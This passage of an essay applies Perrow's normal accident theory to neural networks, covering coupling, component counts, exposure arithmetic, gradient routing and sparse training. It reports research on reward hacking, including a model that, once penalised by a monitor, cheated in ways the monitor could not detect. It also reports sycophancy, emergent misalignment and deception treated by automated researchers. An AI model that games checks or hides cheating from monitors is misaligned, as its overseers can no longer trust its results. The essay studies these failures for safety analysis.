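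The same network is tightly coupled if the fault is in its first layer or a super weight, because nothing makes up for the loss. Arithmetic is also more tightly coupled than summarization in the same model. Averaging these cases would hide the few points where a small fault does the most harm. If self-repair cannot handle a fault, a person or a checking program has to correct it, and they can normally step in only between tokens or after the answer is complete. By then an agent may already have acted on the error.

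## Whether the theory requires distinct parts that fail

Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of several failures, so there must be something that can fail. A network's layers, features and skills only partly qualify as components, and none of them breaks the way a valve does. Most writers who have applied Perrow to AI avoid both problems by treating the whole model as one component of a larger system.

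### The model as one part

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applies the theory to assemblages of sensors, algorithms and human operators. Maas argues that many of these have both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. They are complex because the algorithms are often opaque and nobody can anticipate every situation they will meet. They are tightly coupled because they act quickly and connect to other fast systems, as in high-frequency trading, where an error can spread before anyone notices it. Coupling is looser where a slower institution decides how to act on the output. A court that uses an algorithm to advise on sentences, for example, has some time to catch a mistake. Maas adds that operators of an opaque system may not recognize a near-accident, so they may get few warnings.

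*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns this approach into a checklist. The analyst lists the things an AI can affect, then scores the coupling and complexity around the AI from 1 to 5. Coupling here means the number and strength of the AI's links to other components. In a chemical plant, the analyst could treat the thing affected as an electrical signal, a valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream, and each choice can reveal different dangers. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Perrow's warning that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem". They recommend repeating the analysis with the line in different places, but they only consider lines between the AI and its surroundings.

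This approach works well when the system contains many separate agents. If a company runs hundreds of AI agents that exchange messages while working on a shared task, each agent is a component in Perrow's sense. Engineers can tell the agents apart, stop one while the rest continue, and read their messages. An analyst can study how the agents interact without knowing their weights. But if many agents run on the same model, a flaw in its weights affects all of them at once, so the analyst also needs to consider the inside of the model.

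### Complexity from inside, coupling from outside

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, put the AI of the time among Perrow's complex but loosely coupled systems, along with universities. As evidence of complexity inside the model, they cited GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 with 175 billion weights and inner workings that were very hard to understand. They considered the coupling loose because few systems then fed one model's output into another. They expected AI to move toward the tight coupling of nuclear plants as engineers joined models together. Their example was a self-driving car with a language model connected to its brakes and steering, and they suggested a confirmation screen to loosen the connection.

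They also cite Chan's *Loss of control* (2021), a workshop paper that applied Perrow to AI, on how models can perform badly on real data that differ from their training data. To allow for such weaknesses, they added two properties, incompleteness and availability, to Perrow's chart. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy. They added availability because far more people can run a language model than can build a reactor.

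Their placement is flawed because its two halves describe different systems. If the system is the model, its coupling depends on how its layers and skills affect one another, not on how many other models are attached to it. If the system is a collection of programs, the opaque model is only one component, and the interactions between components may still be simple. For example, a weather station might send its readings to an opaque forecasting model, which sends its forecast to a printer. The connections between these three components are easy to understand even if nobody knows how the model produces the forecast.

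Bianchi and colleagues also describe a change inside models that affects coupling. Early machine translation worked in stages, with separate programs to label the parts of speech, translate the words, and give them the right endings. Engineers could check the result of each stage and stop an error before it reached the next. A modern translation network does the whole job at once and has no such checkpoints. Bianchi and colleagues treat this as an issue of complexity, because it makes the output harder to explain. In Perrow's terms, it also removes buffers, which tightens the coupling.

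Many language models still work after engineers remove a layer, so the loss of checkpoints does not prove that a network is tightly coupled. But this self-repair is less useful to an operator than a checkpoint, because it can hide a failure that a checkpoint would let an engineer see.

### What the single component contains

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that being one object does not make a large model simple. They write that such models "collapse a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion into one component". Engineers who built translation systems in stages had to decide explicitly how the stages would connect. With a single network, they make many of those decisions implicitly when they choose the training data and loss function.

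Most of the hidden components that Kroll and colleagues mean are outside the weights. They count data collection, review procedures, incentives and the choice of what to measure as parts of an AI system. They cite a model that helped decide which American patients received extra care. It used a patient's past medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had much lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. This could have happened even if the training had worked perfectly. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

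Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organizations and technology. In their view, benchmarks and tests of alignment or robustness measure only a component, so they are necessary but cannot establish safety by themselves. Boeing, for instance, argued that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

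This is a good argument against declaring a model safe because of what researchers find inside it, but it does not show that the inside is free of the interactions Perrow described. Dulac and colleagues make the same general point with a valve. An engineer can tell whether a valve is reliable by examining it, but not whether the plant is safe. Similarly, a toxic persona feature is useful when a model writes a villain's lines and harmful when it gives financial advice, so nobody can call the feature safe or unsafe without looking at the rest of the network.

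Kroll and colleagues also disagree with Perrow when they call it a common misconception that disasters result from inherently unforeseeable interactions. In their reading of past disasters, the hazards were well known and organizations failed to act on them. The GPT-4o update partly fits this view, because OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy. Emergent misalignment does not fit it well, because the researchers Evans surveyed had not expected the effect.

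### How the description changes the count

A third position is that whether a model counts as one component or many depends on the level of description someone chooses. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) hold that the answer depends on what an observer can see and how closely the observer looks. An outside auditor may see a content-moderation service as one component, while staff with internal access see a model, filters, human review queues and layers of customization. An engineer with the model's weights could divide the model further into experts, layers and features, although Neumann and Singh are concerned mainly with what surrounds the model.

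They describe chains of models and services as common, so the remark that few systems join models is out of date. In their example, an employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another classifies the situation as a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. The classifier might not have flagged a crisis without the retrieved messages, so the fault may lie in the combination of components.

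Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison for such cases. A cook can take an ingredient out of a salad but not out of a blended soup, and it can be hard to tell which ingredient made a soup taste wrong. The comparison fits a network's weights even better than a chain of services, because companies could record what passes between two services, whereas fine-tuning mixes its effects into weights that already serve other purposes.

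Ladkin (1999), writing about aviation accidents, showed that the same event can be a component failure or an interaction failure, depending on how the analyst divides the system. The Airbus A320 has two computers that control its elevators and ailerons. Suppose each waits for a message from the other before sending its own, so both wait forever. Neither computer has failed, so an analyst who lists them separately will call this an interaction failure, while one who treats the pair as a single component will call it a component failure.

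*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on the theory, adds that the interface between two parts can count as a part. An analyst who accepts this can describe any interaction failure as the failure of an interface.

Ladkin also doubts that any unit stays whole under every reasonable description. A pilot seems to be one unit, but if she misses a warning because she is having a heart attack, the analyst has to consider her body and her thinking separately. The parts that make up a subsystem can also change during a flight, depending on what has already failed. If both of the A320's main elevator computers fail, two computers that normally help control the spoilers take over elevator control. Self-repair in language models has a similar effect, because a layer that contributes little to an answer can become important when researchers disable another.

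Ladkin thinks that many ways of dividing a system into parts are acceptable but some are wrong. He compares the choice to picking two whole numbers that add up to 30. A list of parts passes his test if every failure of the system traces back to a listed part or to the specification. Suppose an engineer leaves the spoiler computers off the list and a software error in them stops the spoilers from working. None of the listed parts has failed and the specification was sound, so the list must be incomplete. By this standard, researchers do not yet have a complete list of parts for a language model. Even with all of them in place, the weight terms that Bushnaq and colleagues found predict text somewhat worse than the original model.

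Two of the ways Ladkin describes to identify subsystems have counterparts in a network:

- **Following the causes.** An Airbus A300 crashed on approach to Taipei in 1998 after it failed to hold the right altitude. An investigator can trace an "altitude control system" from the sensors through the displays and the pilot's eyes and hands to the elevators, even if nobody listed such a system when the aircraft was built. Researchers identify circuits in much the same way, by tracing a behavior through the network.
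- **Following the source.** Hardware comes from manufacturers, software from programmers and pilots from flight schools. A trained model also has several sources, including its original training text, its fine-tuning sets and its reward signals.

The second method gives a sensible way to count failures. In the insecure-code experiment, an analyst could count one flawed training set or 6,000 flawed examples, but only the second count gives the several failures that Perrow's definition requires. The researchers assembled and used the examples as a set, so it makes more sense to count one failure. The changes in the GPT-4o update count as several because OpenAI had tested them separately before combining them. The closed valves and the relief valve at Three Mile Island also count as separate failures, because the staff could have checked them separately.

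Counting failures this way does not require the network to have distinct parts. The interaction term compares a model that has two changes with models that have only one of them, and each change can be spread over every weight. An engineer only needs to be able to vary the two conditions separately. A system accident in a network therefore requires several separate causes, such as two training changes or two elements of a prompt, but they need not be in separate parts.

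Perrow's distinction between incidents and accidents is harder to apply, because it depends on whether damage spreads beyond a part or a unit. In a network without clear boundaries, an analyst can still count the behaviors a fault disturbed but can't tell which subsystem it reached.

### Failure when nothing breaks

Weights do not wear out, leak or stick as mechanical parts can. Apart from hardware faults such as flipped bits, a deployed network performs the same arithmetic throughout its use, and it can produce a disastrous answer even when all of that arithmetic is correct. If only a breakdown counts as a failure, Perrow's theory applies to very little in a network.

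Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Dulac's co-authors, objects to tying accidents to failures. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (2004), she uses Perrow's term "system accident" for accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of individual ones. She classes accidents with multiple or cascading failures as component failure accidents. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires multiple failures, so the two use the term differently.

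The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples. Dulac and colleagues explain that the spacecraft's landing legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but the designers had not considered how the two would affect each other.

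Whether a component failed in Leveson's other example, the Ariane 5 rocket, depends on what counts as failure. Alderson and Doyle attribute the rocket's loss to a software error, while Leveson holds that every component met its requirements. Both descriptions can be true if the software met its specification but the specification was wrong for that rocket.

Dulac and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements. Nobody writes requirements for a feature or an attention head, so neither can be unreliable in this sense. A developer can write requirements for the whole model, such as not deceiving users, and the model can fail to meet them. Under this definition, the model is a single component, as Maas treated it.

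Perrow used the word "failure" broadly. His components include design and procedures, so a badly chosen training set or a missing test can count as a failure even though nothing has broken. The loss of Mars Polar Lander would also involve a failure on this reading, because its designers overlooked an interaction.

Ladkin's term "infelicity" is a more suitable word for what happens among the network's weights. An error has unwanted consequences every time it occurs, but an infelicity helps in some circumstances and harms in others. His example is a safety device that prevents an aircraft's thrust reversers from working until the wheels carry enough weight. Such a device might have prevented the crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in Thailand in 1991, when a reverser apparently deployed in flight. But in Warsaw in 1993, an A320 with the device landed in bad weather with too little weight on its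 wheels. The reversers and speed brakes did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

Two overlapping features in a network are an infelicity of this kind. The overlap lets the network store more features, and it does harm only when certain features are active together. One could therefore adapt Perrow's definition to networks by replacing the interaction of several failures with an unexpected combination of infelicities. This would keep his emphasis on surprise but alter his theory, because an infelicity, unlike a failure, can be present for years while the network works well.

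Leveson goes further and explains accidents as hazards that nobody adequately controlled. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The analyst asks which hazardous states the system can reach and what should have kept it out of them. In the insecure-code model, one such state would be a strongly active toxic persona during an ordinary conversation. The missing control could be harmless questions with good answers, added to the training examples. This explanation doesn't require several failures or distinct parts.

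It is also less selective than Perrow's, because most harm involves a state that somebody could have controlled, whether or not anyone could have expected it. A model that gives dangerous instructions because its developer never trained it to refuse would count, and so would one that becomes hostile after learning to write insecure code. Perrow's theory separates the two cases because an engineer could easily have predicted the first.

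Leveson also shows that investigators can largely choose which cause to name. In 1995, a pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer used that letter for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the pilot's plan led to the wrong entry, including his rush to descend, a chart that labeled Rozo with an "R", and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each of the seven is enough to explain the sequence. An investigator of emergent misalignment could likewise blame the training set, the persona feature or the lack of a broader test.

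### False beliefs about a technology

The sociologist John Downer proposed a rival description that does not depend on failed parts. In "737-Cabriolet" (2011), he defined epistemic accidents as those that happen because engineers' well-founded belief about a technology turns out to be false. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to open a limited hole and release the cabin pressure safely. Instead, many small cracks joined together and the skin tore away.

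Downer and Perrow agree that even careful engineers cannot prevent every accident. In Perrow's theory, a system accident depends on an unusual combination of events that may never recur, so investigators may learn little that helps elsewhere. In Downer's, by contrast, an epistemic accident can recur wherever engineers rely on the same false belief, and an investigation can correct that belief.

Emergent misalignment fits Downer's description better, because it surprised researchers at first but they can now reproduce and partly predict it. By contrast, an error that occurs only when a prompt happens to activate several overlapping features depends on the kind of coincidence Perrow had in mind.

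Downer's theory is less useful than Perrow's for deciding in advance which systems to worry about. Perrow's chart singles out systems by their structure, while Downer's theory suggests worrying about any technology its builders do not yet fully understand, which would include nearly all large neural networks.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

Another objection is that Perrow's two concepts are too vague to test. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, complained in 1999 about "ill-defined concepts" and "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling". Ladkin also noted the lack of measures, though he thought the concepts were good enough for the points Perrow wanted to make.

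Writers on AI have given Hopkins some support by classifying it differently. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article, placed AI with nuclear plants, space missions and DNA sequencing, while Bianchi and colleagues placed it with universities. Maas thought that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. These writers were partly discussing different systems, but even if they had discussed the same one, Perrow gave no procedure for deciding where it belongs. Scores from 1 to 5 do not solve the problem, because they still depend on judgment. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the line between simple and complex interactions is subjective, since a process that confuses a beginner can look simple to an experienced operator.

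The best reply is to define a measure and test it. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes Wolf's 2000 study of oil refineries. Wolf represented each refinery as processing units, pipes and connection points, and used this representation to estimate how many states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. This supports the theory, but Wolf's measure works only for refineries.

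Sammarco measured complexity in computer-controlled systems. He worked at an American mining-safety laboratory that was concerned with computers because mining machines had moved unexpectedly, in some cases injuring or killing people. His approach is a useful precedent for neural networks because he examined how the parts of a system depend on one another rather than whether they wear out.

Sammarco began with a system's requirements, which state how its outputs should depend on its inputs. He drew them as a graph in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. He then proposed 15 measures for three of Perrow's marks of complexity. The number of independent paths through the graph indicates how interconnected the system is. The number of arrows leaving a variable indicates a common-mode connection, and the number entering it indicates how many things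 control it. He illustrated these measures with two graphs of four variables each.

| Measure | Simple chain | Graph with many connections |
|---|---|---|
| Independent paths | 1 | 5 |
| Arrows leaving the first variable | 1 | 3 |
| Arrows entering the last variable | 1 | 3 |

Sammarco tested whether such measures matter to users by having 32 people operate a simulated lighting system. Each person worked through three scenarios in both a more complex and a less complex version, so he could compare their reactions to the two. Half started with the more complex version. After each scenario, participants answered questions about how predictable the system was, how well they could observe what it was doing, and how easy it was to use.

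Five of Sammarco's 15 measures were related to the users' answers by his standard, which included a correlation above 0.25. The system also became less predictable, less observable and less usable as complexity increased. These results show that at least some of Perrow's marks can be measured in a system without parts that wear out. They do not show that the measures predict accidents, because Sammarco studied people's impressions of a simulation. He also concentrated on complexity and did not measure coupling.

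His measures would not work for a neural network without major changes. Filan and colleagues' digit networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Before pruning, each neuron in one hidden layer connects to every neuron in the next, which makes 3 × 256² = 196,608 connections among 1,024 neurons. The usual formula for independent paths gives

connections − neurons + 2 = 195,586

This number is the same for a network with random weights and for one that has learned to read digits, because it measures only the layout that engineers chose. We can't use it to tell which functions the network learned or how they affect one another.

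Measures based on the trained weights or on the network's behavior avoid this problem. The n-cut measures how separate the network's blocks are, the dot product of two gradients measures how a small change to one behavior affects another, and the interaction term measures what two changes do together. Each can come out low, so researchers can test whether a particular network is complex or tightly coupled. But nobody seems to have compared any of them with a record of real accidents, as Wolf did for refineries.

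## Whether accidents are inevitable, and whether coupling can be designed out

Perrow's boldest claim is that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a system accident, however well people run it. The claim might not hold for a neural network with both properties, because it also depends on an argument about safeguards and time.

### Perrow's argument

*Accidents, Normal* gives the argument in roughly four steps:

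1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so every part of a system can fail, including its design and its procedures.
2. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as alarms, buffers and backups.
3. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that defeats the safeguards.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble then spreads before the operators can understand it.

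Each safeguard added to prevent accidents also adds parts and connections, which can fail or interact in new ways. At both the Fermi reactor and Three Mile Island, some of the parts that failed had been added for safety. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, argued that backups may do more harm than good.

An inevitable accident need not be a catastrophe. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 US chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was that deadly, because a catastrophe also requires the right wind and people nearby who have had no warning. Similarly, most bad answers from a chatbot do little damage, because the user ignores them or notices the mistake.

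### Exposure

Even a very rare failure becomes likely if it has enough chances to happen. If each conversation with a model has a probability p of a serious failure, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = one in a billion, this gives:

| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% |
| 100 million | 10% |
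| 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

To keep the chance at 1 percent over a billion conversations, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion.

The formula applies to any system with a constant risk, including a dam, so it does not depend on Perrow's two properties. Those properties help explain why engineers cannot find the remaining failures and bring p down to zero. But p can fall over time. If a plant has a 1 percent risk of an accident in its first year and its engineers halve the risk every year, the yearly risks add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 percent. The chance that the plant ever has an accident is then below 2 percent.

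Inevitability therefore depends on whether engineers remove sources of failure faster than they add them. Perrow himself wrote that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become more linear or more loosely coupled. A developer that replaces its model every few months has less chance to benefit from such gradual repair, because each new set of weights can bring new flaws.

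The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because every copy of a model has the same weights. Two models could both fail in one conversation in a billion on average. The first carries that risk independently in each conversation. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw in its weights that spoils one conversation in a million, and without the flaw it never fails.

| Over a billion conversations | Separate risks | Possible shared flaw |
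|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Typical number if any occur | 1 or 2 | About 1,000 |

For the same average failure rate, shared weights make a first failure less likely, but many more follow if it happens. Conversations may also not be independent, because if somebody publishes a prompt that triggers a flaw, thousands of people can use it the same day.

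Shared weights also weaken backups. If two independent checkers each miss one error in 1,000, together they miss only one in a million. Two copies of one model with the same blind spot would together still miss about one in 1,000.

### Simpler designs instead of more safeguards

According to Dulac and colleagues, Perrow reached his pessimistic conclusion because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Engineers can also cut unnecessary complexity, loosen the coupling, or shape two plugs differently so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. None of these measures requires a complete list of possible accidents, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

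The objection is partly unfair. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow recommended abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back, or redesigning them to be more linear and loosely coupled. He noted that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. He also cited reports that Canadian reactors were safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. The real disagreement is about how practical such redesign is. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow expected "massive redesign and accompanying inefficiencies".

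Another school, high reliability theory, held that well-run organizations can operate dangerous systems with very few accidents, citing mainly aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. High reliability researchers also reported that the staff they studied knew almost everything technical about their work. No developer knows that much about the inside of a large network, so good management alone is a weak safeguard for AI. A more promising question is whether engineers can build a network with looser coupling, and what they would give up by doing so.

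### Training functions into separate weights

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, restricts where the network learns from each kind of example. In its simplest form, the training rule gains a factor m:

new weight = old weight − η × m × (slope of the loss for this example)

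The engineer sets m to 1 for weights in the region assigned to that kind of example and to 0 for the rest. The region's neurons still take part in the forward pass, so other behaviors may come to depend on them. After training, the engineer deletes the region to remove the function.

Cloud and colleagues tried to confine knowledge of virology to part of a language model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on web text to repair the damage, and gave it two biology examples to see whether it would quickly relearn the subject. Its loss on biology was still 0.18 above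 the original, compared with 0.03 on web text. The separation was therefore partial, and it became visible only after the repair.

The region can also take in related material that nobody routed to it. When the researchers routed the word "California" to one dimension of another model's activations, that dimension also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", an effect they call absorption. Once the region contains something useful for related texts, the model uses it for them too and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption helps when engineers cannot label every relevant example.

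Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- For text labeled as belonging to the target subject, only the region's weights may change.
- For text labeled as general, the region is switched off during the forward pass, so the model learns to do without it.
- For unlabeled text, training proceeds normally.

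Training on text labeled as the target subject changes no weights outside the region, so it cannot alter the model that remains after the region is deleted. This decoupling is complete for that text, but it runs in only one direction, because general training keeps changing the activations that the region receives.

Knowledge from unlabeled text can still leak outside the region meant to hold it. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model with 64 million weights, trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the researchers deleted the region, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 percent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and it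 was lower in larger models.

They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for a model trained without biology and its neighboring subjects. When a common method was used to remove the knowledge from a finished model, restoring it took 13 million tokens.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and trains the shared weights with a probability that engineers choose. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject but separates the subject less from the rest of the model, so engineers can adjust the coupling directly.

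In a small model trained on children's stories, switching off the module for a topic left the model about as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training. A model that had never seen stories on the topic matched an ordinary model at 65 percent, because general knowledge of stories is enough to predict much of the text. With the module switched on, the figure was 99 percent. Roland and colleagues then separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into modules in a model with 800 million weights. Switching on several modules together did not harm performance, which is some evidence that they do not interact badly. For models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results stayed close to those of separate models trained on filtered data.

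### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers tried to loosen the coupling within a network without deciding in advance which functions to separate. In Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the training program sets all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every step. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron can affect only a few others.

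Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task, and the circuit alone could perform the task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them.

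This lets an engineer foresee some failures by working out unfamiliar interactions from the circuit diagram. One circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

Some sharing remained, especially in circuits for harder tasks, whose neurons still served other tasks to a lesser extent. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, unlike in ordinary networks.

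The methods differ greatly in price:

| Method | Largest model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | 0.7 billion weights | Worse prediction of general text, and results that depend heavily on the settings |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million weights | 5 to 6 percent more computing for the same general ability |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion weights | In the story model, general ability equal to 94 percent of ordinary training |
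| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more computing |

These results favor Dulac and colleagues for a few chosen subjects, because the loss is modest, but they favor Perrow for a whole network. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. Anthropic, whose staff worked on GRAM, calls the GRAM results preliminary and says it has not used the method in any production model.

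Routing also separates only the functions that somebody has named. Before 2025, nobody would have thought to separate insecure code from hostility toward humans. Even a named function may depend on knowledge that the model needs for other work. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much ordinary biology. Removing all of that biology would make the model useless to a doctor.

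### When safety training causes new problems

If added safeguards bring new interactions, as Perrow argued, safety training should sometimes create problems of its own. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured a clear case in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a number puzzle. The model had to return a solution and a program that checked it, and it earned a reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a check that always passes, or by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once. An automatic monitor could detect only the first kind.

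Without any safeguard, the model learned to replace the check in most of its attempts. It stopped doing this completely when the researchers penalized every attempt that the monitor flagged, but it then deleted the rule in about 26 percent of attempts, up from 1.6 percent before the training. The size of the penalty made little difference. The model cheated less overall, but a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

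The harmful side effect came from one way of using the monitor, and a form of gradient routing avoided it. Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model. Training on flagged attempts could change only one set, while training on other attempts changed both. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by cheating in ways the monitor could not detect. With both sets in place, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the set that had learned from flagged attempts, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. They obtained a similar result with a 32-billion-weight model that learned from recorded examples.

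Two safety goals can also conflict. Consistency training teaches a model to behave more consistently without labeled answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had deliberately given various faults. It reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. They explain that the training strengthens whatever behavior is already stable, so they advise developers to correct sycophancy first and test the model again afterwards. If they are right, the order of the two steps matters, so their effects don't simply add up.

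### Ten failures treated by automated researchers

These side effects do not show that every repair causes new damage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for repairs to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

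Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 percent would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that left even one test no better than before scored zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest test.

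The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the treated models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues checked for damage elsewhere by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the treated model's likely range of scores on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. Some methods failed, so side effects occurred. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults but could not revise their ideas after a trial. For three of these faults, no human idea both passed the check for side effects and improved the score on every safety test.

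Treating one fault at a time does not show whether reducing sycophancy makes deception worse, so Chen and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on all ten faults together. They used models with 32 and 72 billion weights and again reduced the faults. In these experiments they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested. In a third experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent treated an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The treated model scored 65 percent on the safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

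This is good evidence against the strongest form of Perrow's point about safeguards. Repairs can have side effects, but a search through many candidate repairs can find some that do no clear damage on the chosen tests. The search does not select against harm to untested abilities, so those abilities become more important. It would also miss a loss small enough to fall within the normal variation of the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

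Their approach also needs a test for each fault, so it cannot treat one that nobody has identified. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that where results are hard to judge, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and developers could become confident in a model that is still unsafe.

### What engineers can do with a network but not with a reactor

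Developers of neural networks have slack that the operators Perrow described lacked. They can copy a model exactly and damage the copy on purpose while keeping the original. They can rerun the same input any number of times and record every activation. They can also restore old weights and test a new model before anyone depends on it. A reactor's owner can run simulations, but cannot melt the core as an experiment and then restore it.

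Testing before release is the most useful of them, but the exposure formula shows that a developer would need a very large number of tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that passes a million tests could still fail about 3 times in a million, or 3,000 times in a billion conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, engineers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, all typical of real use.

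Releasing a model to a few users first helps, and identical copies are an advantage here. A flaw that spoils one conversation in a million would almost certainly appear within the first 10 million conversations, and once engineers have a fix, they can apply it to every copy they control. But somebody must recognize the flaw, and the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release generally liked it.

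These options are worth less once a model acts in the world:

- **Copies.** An engineer can copy the weights but not the bank account, website or patient that the model is dealing with.
- **Replay.** Running a model again shows how it reached a decision, provided that someone kept a full record of its inputs. It does not show how other people would have responded to a different decision.
- **Restored weights.** By the time OpenAI had restored the earlier GPT-4o, people had already received several days of flattering advice. An agent can send an email or delete a file in seconds.
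- **Tests.** A test is harmless only while the model's actions stay inside it. If an agent has internet access during a test, its mistakes can affect outsiders before the developer has released anything.

If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, because other people can go on running their own copies.
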